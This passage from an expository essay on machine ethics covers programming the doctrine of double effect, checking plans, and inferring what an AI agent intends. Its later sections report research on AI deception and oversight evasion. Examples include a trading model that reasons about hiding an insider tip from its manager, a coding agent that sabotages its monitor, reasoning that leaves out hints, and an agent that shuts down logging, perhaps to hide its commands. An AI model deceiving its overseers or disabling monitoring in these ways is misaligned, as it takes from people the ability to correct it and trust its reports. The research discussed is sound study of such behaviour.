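2. *u(c) ≥ 0* for every intended consequence *c*. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. *u(c) > 0* for at least one intended consequence *c*. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no consequences *c* and *d* of the action for which *c ⇝ d*, *u(c) < 0* and *u(d) > 0*. Nothing bad brings about anything good.
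5. *Σ u(c) > 0*, adding up all the consequences *c* that the action causes. The good outweighs the bad.

Throwing the switch in Bystander meets all five conditions, with a total of −1 + 5 = 4. The conditions also give a plausible verdict on a care robot trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it can't motivate him. His false belief (−1) gets him exercising, which makes him healthy (+5). If the program deletes the false belief, he doesn't exercise, so condition 4 forbids the lie. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself could assign the −1 to the lie instead, and condition 1 would then forbid the lie.

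### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher discovered how strict condition 4 is when their smart home did not evacuate a burning house. The programmers expected that, in a fire at night, it would turn on the lights so that people could see their way out, and attempt an evacuation. But having the lights on had a utility of −1, while people being safe had a utility of +10.

If the program sets "lights on" to false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Having the lights on is therefore a but-for cause of safety, and since its utility is negative, condition 4 forbids the plan. The total utility of +9 satisfies condition 5, but an action must meet every condition. Condition 4 doesn't depend on how large the utilities are, so the house would refuse the plan even if safety had a utility of a million.

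Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on:

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | −1 | 0 |
| Electricity used | not listed | −1 |
| People safe | +10 | +10 |
| Total | +9 | +9 |
| Does the item worth −1 cause safety? | yes | no |
| Condition 4 | fails | passes |

In the revised model, the program can delete the use of electricity and leave the lights on, so people still get out, even though nothing about the house or the fire has changed. The revision also isn't obviously right, since a bulb needs current to shine. An engineer could reasonably model the electricity as a cause of the light, in which case the house would again not start the evacuation.

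More worryingly, if the modeller listed the man's death separately from the collision, the same repair would stop condition 4 from forbidding the shove in Footbridge. This is the problem of closeness again. We need a reason to separate electricity from light that doesn't also justify separating death from being hit by a trolley, and the formulas don't provide one.

Dennis and Fisher's example lists people leaving and the lights being on as intended consequences, but not people being safe. The lights therefore also break condition 2, and condition 3 fails unless leaving has a positive utility of its own. Moving the cost of the electricity lets the example meet conditions 2 and 4, but the modeller should also list safety as intended. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, which Dennis presented in 2021, contains an earlier version in which leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Since people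 become safe by leaving, condition 4 would forbid the evacuation even in daylight.

Dennis and Fisher's wording of condition 4 is also stricter than HERA's, because it lets a bad consequence cause only other bad consequences. Suppose the workman's death in Bystander leaves a shift unfilled, and the modeller gives that a utility of 0. HERA's formula permits turning the trolley, but Dennis and Fisher's forbids it.

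Each line of the smart-home model looks sensible, so they argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model. They recommend also checking what the program does in particular situations. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, had done this with model checking, which examines every possible run of a program. They proved that their house always attempts to evacuate in a fire, but only when it uses utilitarian reasoning or a version of Kant's ethics. They gave electricity its own variable and removed the penalty for leaving whenever there was a fire. Their program also works out each action's goals from the system's general goals, because users found it hard to list the goals for each action.

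### Surgery and the sinking boat

Condition 4 would forbid surgery if the modeller assigned −1 to the incision and +10 to the recovery. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that current approaches either forbid surgery or need someone to list it as an exception. It proposes checking instead whether a surgeon's policy would still work if everyone adopted it. Cutting willing patients would still save their lives, so the surgeon may operate. This seems right, although people still have to give the program common-sense and causal facts.

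HERA's rule is stricter than both the absolute and non-absolute versions of double effect, because it forbids even trivial harms as means. A programmer could imitate the non-absolute version by dropping condition 4 and multiplying any harm used as a means by some arbitrary number, such as five. The smart home would then evacuate, because 10 − 5 is positive. The shove in Footbridge would still be forbidden if it saved five lives, because 5 − 5 is zero, but it would be permissible if it saved six.

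In another respect, HERA is too permissive. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe an overloaded boat that will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. HERA permits this. They explain that the man would drown anyway, so throwing him overboard isn't a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledge in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that the but-for test can't handle such cases. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the test doesn't count the shot as a cause of his death.

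Nobody ends up worse off in the original boat case, so one might accept the verdict. Suppose instead that the boat will drift into shallow water before it sinks, and that only the biggest man is tall enough to stand there. Throwing him overboard then kills a man who would have lived. HERA still permits it. The boat stays afloat once he leaves it, whether or not he dies, so his death is a side effect, and the total is −1 + 3 = 2. This case is much more like Footbridge, but the formulas do not reflect the resemblance.

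Lindner and Bentzen's version of Kant does better here. It counts a person as a means if something that affects that person brings about the agent's goal, and it requires that the person also benefit from the goal. Throwing the man overboard affects him and keeps the boat afloat, but he doesn't benefit from the others' survival, so the crew may not do it. A patient who needs an amputation does benefit, so the surgeon may operate. This resembles Quinn's test of whether the agent's plan involves the victim. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a second reading, which counts everyone affected by a direct consequence of the action as a means. That reading would forbid turning the trolley in Bystander, and they leave the modeller to choose between the two.

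### From single actions to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can be misleading. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended the principles to whole plans. Their models include the agent's actions and outside events that happen at set times, such as the movement of a trolley.

To test whether a harm is a means to a goal, the program deletes the harm from the effects of one or more actions in the plan and runs the plan again. If the goal now fails, the harm was a means. The program has to try different combinations of deletions, because deleting a single occurrence or every occurrence can miss a means. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The person can still see it if the program deletes the light from either action alone, but not if it deletes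 the light from both. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change whether the lamp ends up on, but deleting one does.

The trolley cases come out as follows:

| | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the action itself | 0 | −1 |
| Total if the agent acts | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Total if the agent does nothing | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Is the one person's death a means? | no | yes |
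| Double effect | permits acting | forbids acting (conditions 1 and 4) |
| Utilitarian principle | permits only acting | permits only acting |

The totals are identical, so the difference comes only from conditions 1 and 4. Condition 1 fails because the modellers assigned −1 to pushing. Condition 4 fails because they describe the man as either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". When the program deletes "dead on the track", it puts him back on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five. If being on the track and being dead were separate facts, the program could delete his death and leave him in the trolley's path.

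The definition has another problem in a more realistic model, where the push only moves the man and the trolley then kills him. It deletes effects from the agent's actions, not from outside events, so it could never count his death as a means. Only the −1 for pushing would then forbid the push.

Since these programs record which condition an action breaks, they can also explain their verdicts. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that lets a user propose an alternative plan and see why it is judged differently. In the paper's example, a robot can get an elderly man to exercise by lying or by begging. The program reports that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying is bad. This explanation shows the user which rule decided the verdict, but gives no support for the rule beyond the modeller's original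 judgement that lying is bad.

### How hard is it to check a plan?

The number of combinations grows quickly. If a harmful effect occurs 30 times in a plan, there are more than a billion sets of occurrences to delete. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that checking a plan under double effect is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that a plan uses a harm as a means consists of the harm and the actions to delete it from. The program can check this proof by running the altered plan once to see whether the goal fails. But finding the right combination, or showing that there isn't one, may take very long.

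"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of requirements. Each choice of deletions corresponds to a choice of values, and the result changes only if the values satisfy every requirement. A fast general method for checking plans would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

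Checking a plan under the utilitarian principle is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The program must find out whether any other plan would have led to a better result, and the better plan may be too long to write down in practice. To prove that it is this hard, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel take an arbitrary planning problem and add two goods worth 1 each. The agent can get the first immediately but must solve the problem to get the second. Taking only the first is permissible if and only if the problem has no solution, so a program that could check that plan could also tell whether the problem is solvable.

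Double effect is therefore probably easier to check in the worst case because the program looks at only one plan, although either check may be quick for a short plan. But ignoring the alternatives means the program can permit a plan that kills a bystander when another plan would achieve the same goal and kill nobody. Condition 5 requires only that the good outweigh the harm, so it doesn't include Walzer's demand that agents try to reduce the harm they cause.

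### When every option is bad

Requiring an action's total utility to be positive can forbid every option. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel discuss a robot that doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. It starts by giving each of four possibilities a probability of 25%, and updates these probabilities when it sees people praise or condemn things. After someone praises a cake and someone else condemns a killing, the robot is 80% confident that double effect permits baking and 20% confident that it permits killing. In one of the four possibilities, both outcomes are bad, with utilities of −1 for the cake and −3 for the deaths. The utilitarian principle then permits baking the cake as the lesser evil, but double effect forbids both options because neither has a good consequence to intend or a positive total utility.

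The same thing can happen in Bystander. HERA permits turning the trolley because the survival of the five counts as +5. If the modeller counted only deaths, turning it would score −1 and letting it run −5. The options would still rank in the same order, so the utilitarian verdict wouldn't change. But turning the trolley would now fail conditions 3 and 5, so double effect's verdict depends on where the modeller sets the zero point of the scale.

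The version for plans is also flawed because it adds up every fact in the final state, including those the agent had nothing to do with. If the model also recorded that an earthquake elsewhere had killed ten people (−10), the total for turning the trolley would fall from 4 to −6, and the program would forbid turning it. HERA's original condition avoids this by counting only what the action causes. Comparing each option with doing nothing would deal with both problems, as long as condition 3 also counted preventing a harm as a good.

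A robot still needs a default for when the program forbids all its actions. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues make their agent do nothing, which could be the worst option. In the smart home, it means leaving people in a fire. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes the general trade-off with strict rules. They save computing time because the program can skip the plans they exclude, but a plan has more chances to break a rule as the program considers more people and longer periods, and in extreme cases the rules exclude every plan.

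### Following the actual chain of causes

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) had already rejected the but-for test. In its example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she hadn't. The but-for test therefore doesn't count her throw as a cause, though she plainly broke the bottle.

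Their program instead follows what actually happened. An event causes a fact if it makes the fact true, and a fact causes an event if the event needed that fact and took place. The program links these steps into chains, so it counts Suzy's throw as a cause whatever Billy would have done. Identifying prevention still requires reasoning about what didn't happen. One event prevents another if it removes something the second event needed, everything else the second event needed is in place, and the second event doesn't occur.

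In their version of Footbridge, the agent can push an onlooker onto the second section of the track, ahead of five people on the fourth. The train hits the onlooker and stops. The program classifies this crash as bad because it kills him, and determines that it prevents a second crash, with the five. A rule against using one bad event to prevent another therefore forbids the push. In Bystander, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five, and the later crash on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule allows the agent to throw the switch.

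Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to work out for itself whether a killing is intentional, and criticised programs by Pereira and Saptawijaya for labelling killings as intentional in advance. They largely succeed, and their program forbids the push in Footbridge without treating it as bad in itself. But this verdict also depends on how the modeller divides up events. In their model, the crash is a single event that both kills the man and stops the train. If his death were a separate event after the crash, it would prevent nothing, and the rule would no longer forbid the push.

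They also combine the conditions on means and intention into one rule, arguing that using something as a means amounts to intending it. That is reasonable for means, but people can also intend a harm that isn't a means to anything else. For example, a pilot who bombs a factory partly because he wants the family next door dead would pass the combined rule.

For proportionality, the program compares the number of people involved in the bad event with the number who benefit. This avoids the difficulty about zero, since causing one death to prevent five is acceptable even though any death is bad. But it doesn't distinguish between different kinds of harm. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2016), in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, object that the comparison relies only on numbers, and propose that the agent judge whether each bad fact is proportionate to some good one. Suppose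 Sam steals a sweet and expects both guilt and punishment. He thinks the guilt is proportionate to the pleasure of the sweet, but the punishment isn't. One version of their test forbids the theft because it requires every bad fact to be proportionate to some good one. A more lenient version permits it because it requires only that each good fact have at least one bad fact proportionate to it. Neither version adds harms together, so even the stricter one would let a single benefit justify any number of small harms.

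Following the actual chain can also produce odd results. If a fire sets off an evacuation that makes people safe, this method counts the fire as a cause of their safety. The but-for test gives a better answer, because without the fire they would have been safe anyway.

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) continued this line of work with a more careful definition of a cause from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Roughly, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In their example, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines, and either one's waste would pollute a lake enough to leave a village without water. If both discharge waste at once, each is a cause, even though the other's waste alone would have left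 the village without water. If the loudspeaker factory discharges first, it alone is the cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues also warn against shortcuts in modelling. If a programmer makes death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, and five deaths a built-in effect of doing nothing, both options become bad in themselves and Condition 1 forbids both. Comparing the world before and after the action isn't reliable either. If a hitman shoots one of the workmen before the trolley arrives, that death would be attributed to the agent at the switch. They recommend that the lever affect only the trolley's movement, and that the program work out the rest. This seems to be good advice, but the modeller must then describe far more of the world.

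### Proposals since 2025

More recent work helps people write models and offers ways to combine theories, but it provides no settled replacement for the means test. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticizes HERA because a person must build its causal models in advance and the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. *Principles2Plan* (2025) reduces the work by having a language model and a person together turn principles such as beneficence into rules for planning software. The person is needed because the right interpretation of a principle depends on the situation and is often controversial. Human oversight has limits too, since the specialists who wrote the smart home's model didn't foresee that it would refuse to evacuate.

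*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) combines several moral theories in plans whose outcomes are uncertain. The theories in its experiments include an absolute ban on stealing and a rule that allows stealing with compensation. Running times tended to increase with the number of moral considerations.

*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) uses causal models to represent how people judge harm. According to this psychological theory, people fit what they see to a simple template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim. They simplify situations with more participants until the template fits. A machine that copied this process might predict people's judgements well, but it would also copy their simplifications.

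*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers agents with their own internal models of the world. It distinguishes two definitions of harm: a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, or if the person would have been better off without it. These can give different results for the man who is already dying of poison when he is shot, since the shot kills him but may leave him no worse off. Either definition can be applied to the agent's internal model, but that model may differ from the one its programmers would have written. If a robot's model doesn't link pushing a man off a bridge to his death, a check based on that model won't detect the harm.

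## How can anyone establish what an artificial agent intends?

HERA can't infer what an agent intends, because someone has to list the intended consequences of each action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a program to derive intentions from other facts about the agent. They use a logic with separate operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. The formula **I**(*a*, *t*, *φ*) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that *φ* be true. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then works out what follows from a description of the case.

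### Intention as a logical operator

In this system, an action complies with double effect if it meets four conditions:

- **F1:** The action isn't forbidden in itself.
- **F2:** The net utility of its effects, up to some chosen time, is greater than a positive threshold *γ*.
- **F3:** The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To apply F3, the program must prove that the agent intends something good, but it only has to fail to prove that the agent intends something bad. If the program has very little information about an agent, the agent will therefore pass the second half of the condition easily.

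The program derives a good intention from an obligation. An agent intends to do something if it knows what situation it is in, believes that it ought to do that thing in that situation, and really ought to do it. In the trolley cases, the programmers state that the agent ought to keep the people on the main track alive, and the program derives that the agent intends them to live.

This rule describes a conscientious agent, but people often know what they ought to do and intend something else. Bringsjord and other colleagues had earlier used a version of the same logic to model giving in to temptation. If engineers build a machine around the rule, the derivation will be correct by design. An investigator who applies the rule to any other machine is assuming what they want to find out.

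### Deleting the people involved

To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the people and objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still occurs. This is close to Thomson's test of imagining that the one person vanishes. It handles the problem of closeness better than checking only whether the good effect would occur without the death. Because the program deletes the person entirely, a programmer can't turn the death into a side effect by listing it separately from the collision.

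Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects. This problem is serious in medicine. Suppose a drug weakens a patient before curing him, which was Cajetan's example of a side effect. If the program deletes everyone involved in the weakness, it deletes the patient, leaving nobody to cure. The weakness therefore counts as a means, so a medical robot could not give the drug.

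The researchers simulated versions of Bystander and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold *γ* is 0.5. Acting leaves one person dead instead of two, a gain of 1, so both actions pass F2. The program also computes that neither action is forbidden and that the agent intends to save the two. Throwing the switch passes all four conditions, while pushing the third person fails only F4.

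Pushing passes F3, which is odd because the agent plans to stop a trolley with a man's body. But the logic has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends the means. The difference between the two verdicts therefore comes entirely from the deletion test, which doesn't refer to intention.

The researchers left out a fifth condition, that the agent wishes the situation were different and that it did not have to act. Checking for this kind of regret requires working out what the agent would prefer in circumstances that don't exist, which is hard to compute. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) still leaves this condition for future work. The paper proposes an AI that locks a gun unless firing it would be permissible, so the system would have to know the intentions of the person holding the gun.

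### Utilities and the gray box

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an agent's utilities are not enough to establish what it intends. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. They also imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but only one complies with double effect, because the other has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can.

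The researchers present the cars as having the same utilities, which is strange, since a car that likes killing dogs presumably assigns a higher utility to dead dogs. The example makes more sense if the utilities belong to whoever is checking the cars. The million-dollar example is better, but it shows only that intentions depend on beliefs as well as utilities. The researchers accept that intentions depend on both, but leave open how the two combine.

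They conclude that anyone who wants to verify a system must be able to establish, at any moment, what it intends and what it must not do. They call this the "gray box" requirement, because the rest of the system can stay hidden. The intentions of a conventional planning program are easy to establish, since someone gives it an explicit goal. A system that only maximises a reward needs goal states as well. A system that just takes in information and produces actions can't be verified. One could ask it what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer.

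### Reading intentions from choices

Other researchers calculate intentions from an agent's beliefs and preferences, assuming that it does whatever it expects to be best. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues delete outcomes from the agent's decision problem and recalculate its best plan. On their account, the agent intends an outcome if deleting it changes the plan, or if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose deletion changes the plan. Deleting only the workman's death doesn't change the plan in either Bystander or Loop, but deleting the collision in Loop does.

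Because an observer may not know the agent's preferences, the researchers start with probabilities for what the agent might want and update them after seeing what it does. Suppose that Hank turns a trolley away from one person and towards two strangers. If the one is also a stranger, Hank may well want the two dead, but if the one is his brother, Hank probably wants to save him. The method's predictions correlated closely (0.97) with the judgements of 100 participants. It is therefore good at predicting which intentions people will attribute to Hank, but this result doesn't show that their attributions are correct.

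Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask instead whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. Write *EU(a)* for the expected utility of action *a*, given the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Write *EU(b | Y as under a)* for the expected utility of an alternative *b* if the outcomes in the set *Y* still turned out as they would under *a*. By doing *a*, the agent intends to affect the outcomes in *O* if some set *Y* includes *O* and meets two conditions:

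1. *EU(a) ≤ EU(b | Y as under a)* for at least one relevant alternative *b*.
2. No smaller part of *Y* meets condition 1.

The first condition means that once *Y* is guaranteed, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*. The second excludes by-products. *Y* can contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if Rufus were certain to die anyway. He would lose his reason only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

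In a small example, a software agent shares a server with a colleague's program. Finishing its own task is worth 10 to the agent, stopping the colleague's program −2, and the effort of acting −1. In the first case, the agent stops the program to free the memory it needs. In the second, it restarts the server to install an update it needs, and the restart happens to stop the program.

| | Stops the program to free memory | Restarts the server to install an update |
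|---|---|---|
| Acting | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting, if the program would stop anyway | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| Does the agent intend to stop the program? | yes, because 7 ≤ 8 | no, because 7 > −2 |
| Acting, if stopping the program didn't help | −2 − 1 = −3 | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |

The last row shows what each agent would do if stopping the program no longer freed any memory. The first agent would leave the program alone, because it would do better to wait, but the second would still restart the server.

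But Kamm's party example shows that a change like this doesn't always reveal an intention. The host would cancel the party if his friends weren't going to feel indebted, so he intends their indebtedness on the 2015 definition. He doesn't on the 2018 definition, because he would still want to give the party for the fun if they were going to feel indebted anyway. Both definitions count the collision in Loop as intended. The 2018 definition therefore supports Otsuka's view that Kamm's distinction applies to the party but not to Loop.

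Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account doesn't solve the problem of closeness. As with HERA, the verdict depends on how the modeller divides up events. The passer-by in Loop intends the workman's death only if a single variable covers both the collision and the death. They suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the workman without killing him. This gives the modeller a reason for the choice, but it requires knowing how the agent thinks.

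### From definitions to experiments

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and corrects a fault in how it identifies the particular outcome an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best outcome that the agent considers possible, even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a video app's recommendation system is rewarded for viewing time. Its best outcome might be that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

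They also offer a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to every such guarantee and would never change its behaviour without gaining from it. No language model is that consistent, though the researchers argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful.

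Researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but dropped the hints if the user mentioned bananas first, and kept hinting if the user mentioned apples instead. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

Another test gave a misleading result when GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, and it is hard to edit a prompt without risking such side effects.

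These definitions also assume that the agent has a causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent that learns from rewards may act intentionally even if it can't predict the effects of its actions. It cites a definition by Quillien and German, on which an agent intended an outcome if the agent's attitude towards that outcome caused the outcome. This definition covers more machines, but an investigator would have to identify the machine's attitudes.

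### What a language model writes about its reasons

*Why did my model do that?* describes a hypothetical company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors the agent. This looks like sabotage, but the agent could be confused, and the two problems need different fixes. *Model Incrimination* argues that such behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model is misaligned.

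The most obvious evidence of what an artificial agent intends is the reasoning that many models write before they act. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip. When it later had to report to its manager, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using the tip. This is hard to read as anything but a plan to deceive.

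However, written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. In other experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases. An agent might similarly rely on a harm without mentioning it.

A model can also write out its reasoning after it has made its decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. On easy questions, the probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On difficult questions, the reasoning seemed genuine. Passages where a model changed course appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift. Written reasons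 are probably better evidence about difficult decisions than about routine ones.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested language models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. Once a model had stated a plan, its words predicted whether it would bid too high or too low. But when the researchers changed the instructions, changes in the models' language didn't track changes in their bids. For example, giving a model a cautious persona made it talk much more about risk and bid less accurately. Training an agent to describe every harm as a regrettable side effect might likewise change its descriptions without improving its choices.

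If we ask the model afterwards, a true account of its internal states can look the same as an invented one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model about it. Models sometimes noticed the concept and identified it correctly, so their reports aren't always invented. But explaining why it acted is much harder for a model than noticing a planted concept.

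### Looking inside the model

Probes could in principle show what an agent believed when it caused a harm. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids with walls and trained probes to reconstruct its picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded picture. Someone watching only the moves might have concluded that the agent wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been mistaken about where things were. Similarly, an agent that runs over someone it hasn't detected doesn't intend to hit that person.

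The evidence that the agent acted on this picture is weaker than the 57.9% suggests. Overall, its moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. The researchers attribute this to blur in the decoded picture, and the fit improved when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right. Altering the model's activity in a single layer didn't change its behaviour, and the researchers had to alter all the layers at once to have an effect. A probe may therefore find information that the agent isn't using.

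Even a perfect map would show only what the agent believed about its surroundings. To apply double effect, we would also need to know whether the agent was counting on the harm to achieve its goal. When Anthropic tried to learn more from internal evidence, none of its predictors with tools for examining a model's internals outperformed one that saw only the transcript.

### Changing the situation

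The definitions of intention concern what an agent would do if its circumstances were different, so the most direct evidence comes from changing those circumstances and observing what it does. Anthropic's CHIVE system automates this by collecting 30 responses to each prompt and using a second model to flag unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and collecting new responses. Because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

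*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes scoring intention on a scale from 0 to 1. Its "intention quotient" measures how close an agent's behaviour comes to achieving or avoiding a particular outcome. If the record of what happened provides too little evidence, the method generates alternative versions of events to increase confidence. But an agent that has the intention could still score low because it is incompetent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this difficulty by using smaller tasks to estimate what a model can do, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a goal.

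Behaviour can also suggest a goal that isn't there. In those of Arghal and colleagues' grids that had a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Other cases remain ambiguous even after an experimenter compares several situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model may be playing a deceptive character, or that a prompt may have changed its beliefs. If its beliefs changed, a model that contradicts its earlier statement could be honest both times.

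Researchers can mislead themselves too. Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of scheming by AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace found from videos that trainers had unconsciously prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the right signs. If an experimenter tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it then disables a safeguard, the experiment needs a control condition without that instruction. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models are good at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

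To investigate why the agent shut down a logging service on a server that was running out of memory, a reviewer could run copies of it from just before the shutdown. If they also shut the service down when there is plenty of memory, the shortage probably wasn't the reason. The reviewer could then tell some copies that a second log, which they can't reach, records every command. An agent that only wanted to hide its commands would then have no reason to shut down the first log. But mentioning the second log might also suggest to the agent that someone is watching it, much as mentioning the explosive changed more than GPT-4's beliefs about what the user knew. Even without this problem, the test might not show what the original agent intended. If 20 of 30 copies behave as though they are hiding something, the reviewer learns what the model tends to do, but not whether the original agent was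 like those 20 or the other 10.

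## Can the doctrine of triple effect be programmed?

Most programs for double effect check whether the good result depends on the harm. That test is too coarse for triple effect, which can permit a rescue that depends on a harm, provided that the agent acts because the harm will occur and not in order to bring it about. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya have tried to program this distinction in two systems, ACORDA and QUALM.

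### Rules, assumptions and constraints

Both systems use logic programming, in which a program is a list of rules. The rule *A ← B, C* means that A is true if B and C are both true. A rule with nothing after the arrow states a fact. Rules can also contain *not B*, which roughly means that nothing in the program makes B true.

Such a program can reason backwards, which logicians call abduction. It starts from something it has to explain or achieve and looks for assumptions that would make it true. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, give the example of a closed library. The library closes at weekends, and on weekdays if a strike or a renovation keeps the librarians away. The program finds three explanations for the closure: a weekend, a weekday with a strike, or a weekday with a renovation. If the city allows renovations only at weekends, a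 constraint (a rule that excludes certain combinations) removes the last explanation.

In a trolley case, the possible assumptions are the agent's actions, the goal is to save the five people, and the constraints exclude whatever a moral principle forbids.

### ACORDA excludes first and counts afterwards

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya used ACORDA to model six trolley cases. The program works out the consequences of each available action. A constraint first discards any action that involves intentional killing, however many lives it would save, and a preference rule then picks the remaining action that leads to the fewest deaths. In Bystander, watching and throwing the switch both satisfy the constraint, and the program selects throwing the switch because it leads to one death instead of five.

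In this version of Footbridge, there can also be a heavy rock on the bridge. The program shoves the rock if there is one and otherwise watches. It rules out shoving the man because it counts a killing as intentional if the object that stops the trolley is a human being.

The same rule distinguishes two cases in which the agent throws a switch and a man falls to his death. In Drop Man, the switch drops him from a footbridge and his body stops the trolley. In Collapse Bridge, the whole footbridge falls with him on it, and the bridge stops the trolley. ACORDA forbids throwing the switch in Drop Man and permits it in Collapse Bridge, as double effect requires. But in Bystander, the modellers simply wrote that the killing is unintentional, the kind of advance labelling Berreby and colleagues criticised.

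Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted their program to triple effect by redefining intentional killing. In their new version of Loop, either a heavy man is already standing on the side track, or the side track is empty and the agent can shove a man onto it after throwing the switch. Only the shove counts as intentional killing. The program therefore throws the switch if the man is already there, and lets the five die if the track is empty.

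They explain the difference by a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which lets the program check whether something is true without assuming any further action to make it true. When the man is already on the track, the program only has to check that he is there. This captures part of Kamm's idea, since relying on a fact is different from arranging it.

But the new triple-effect definition works only in the program it was written for. It checks for an ending in which the agent placed the man on the side track, and the Footbridge program has no label for that ending. If used there unchanged, the definition would no longer exclude the shove.

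### The foggy loop

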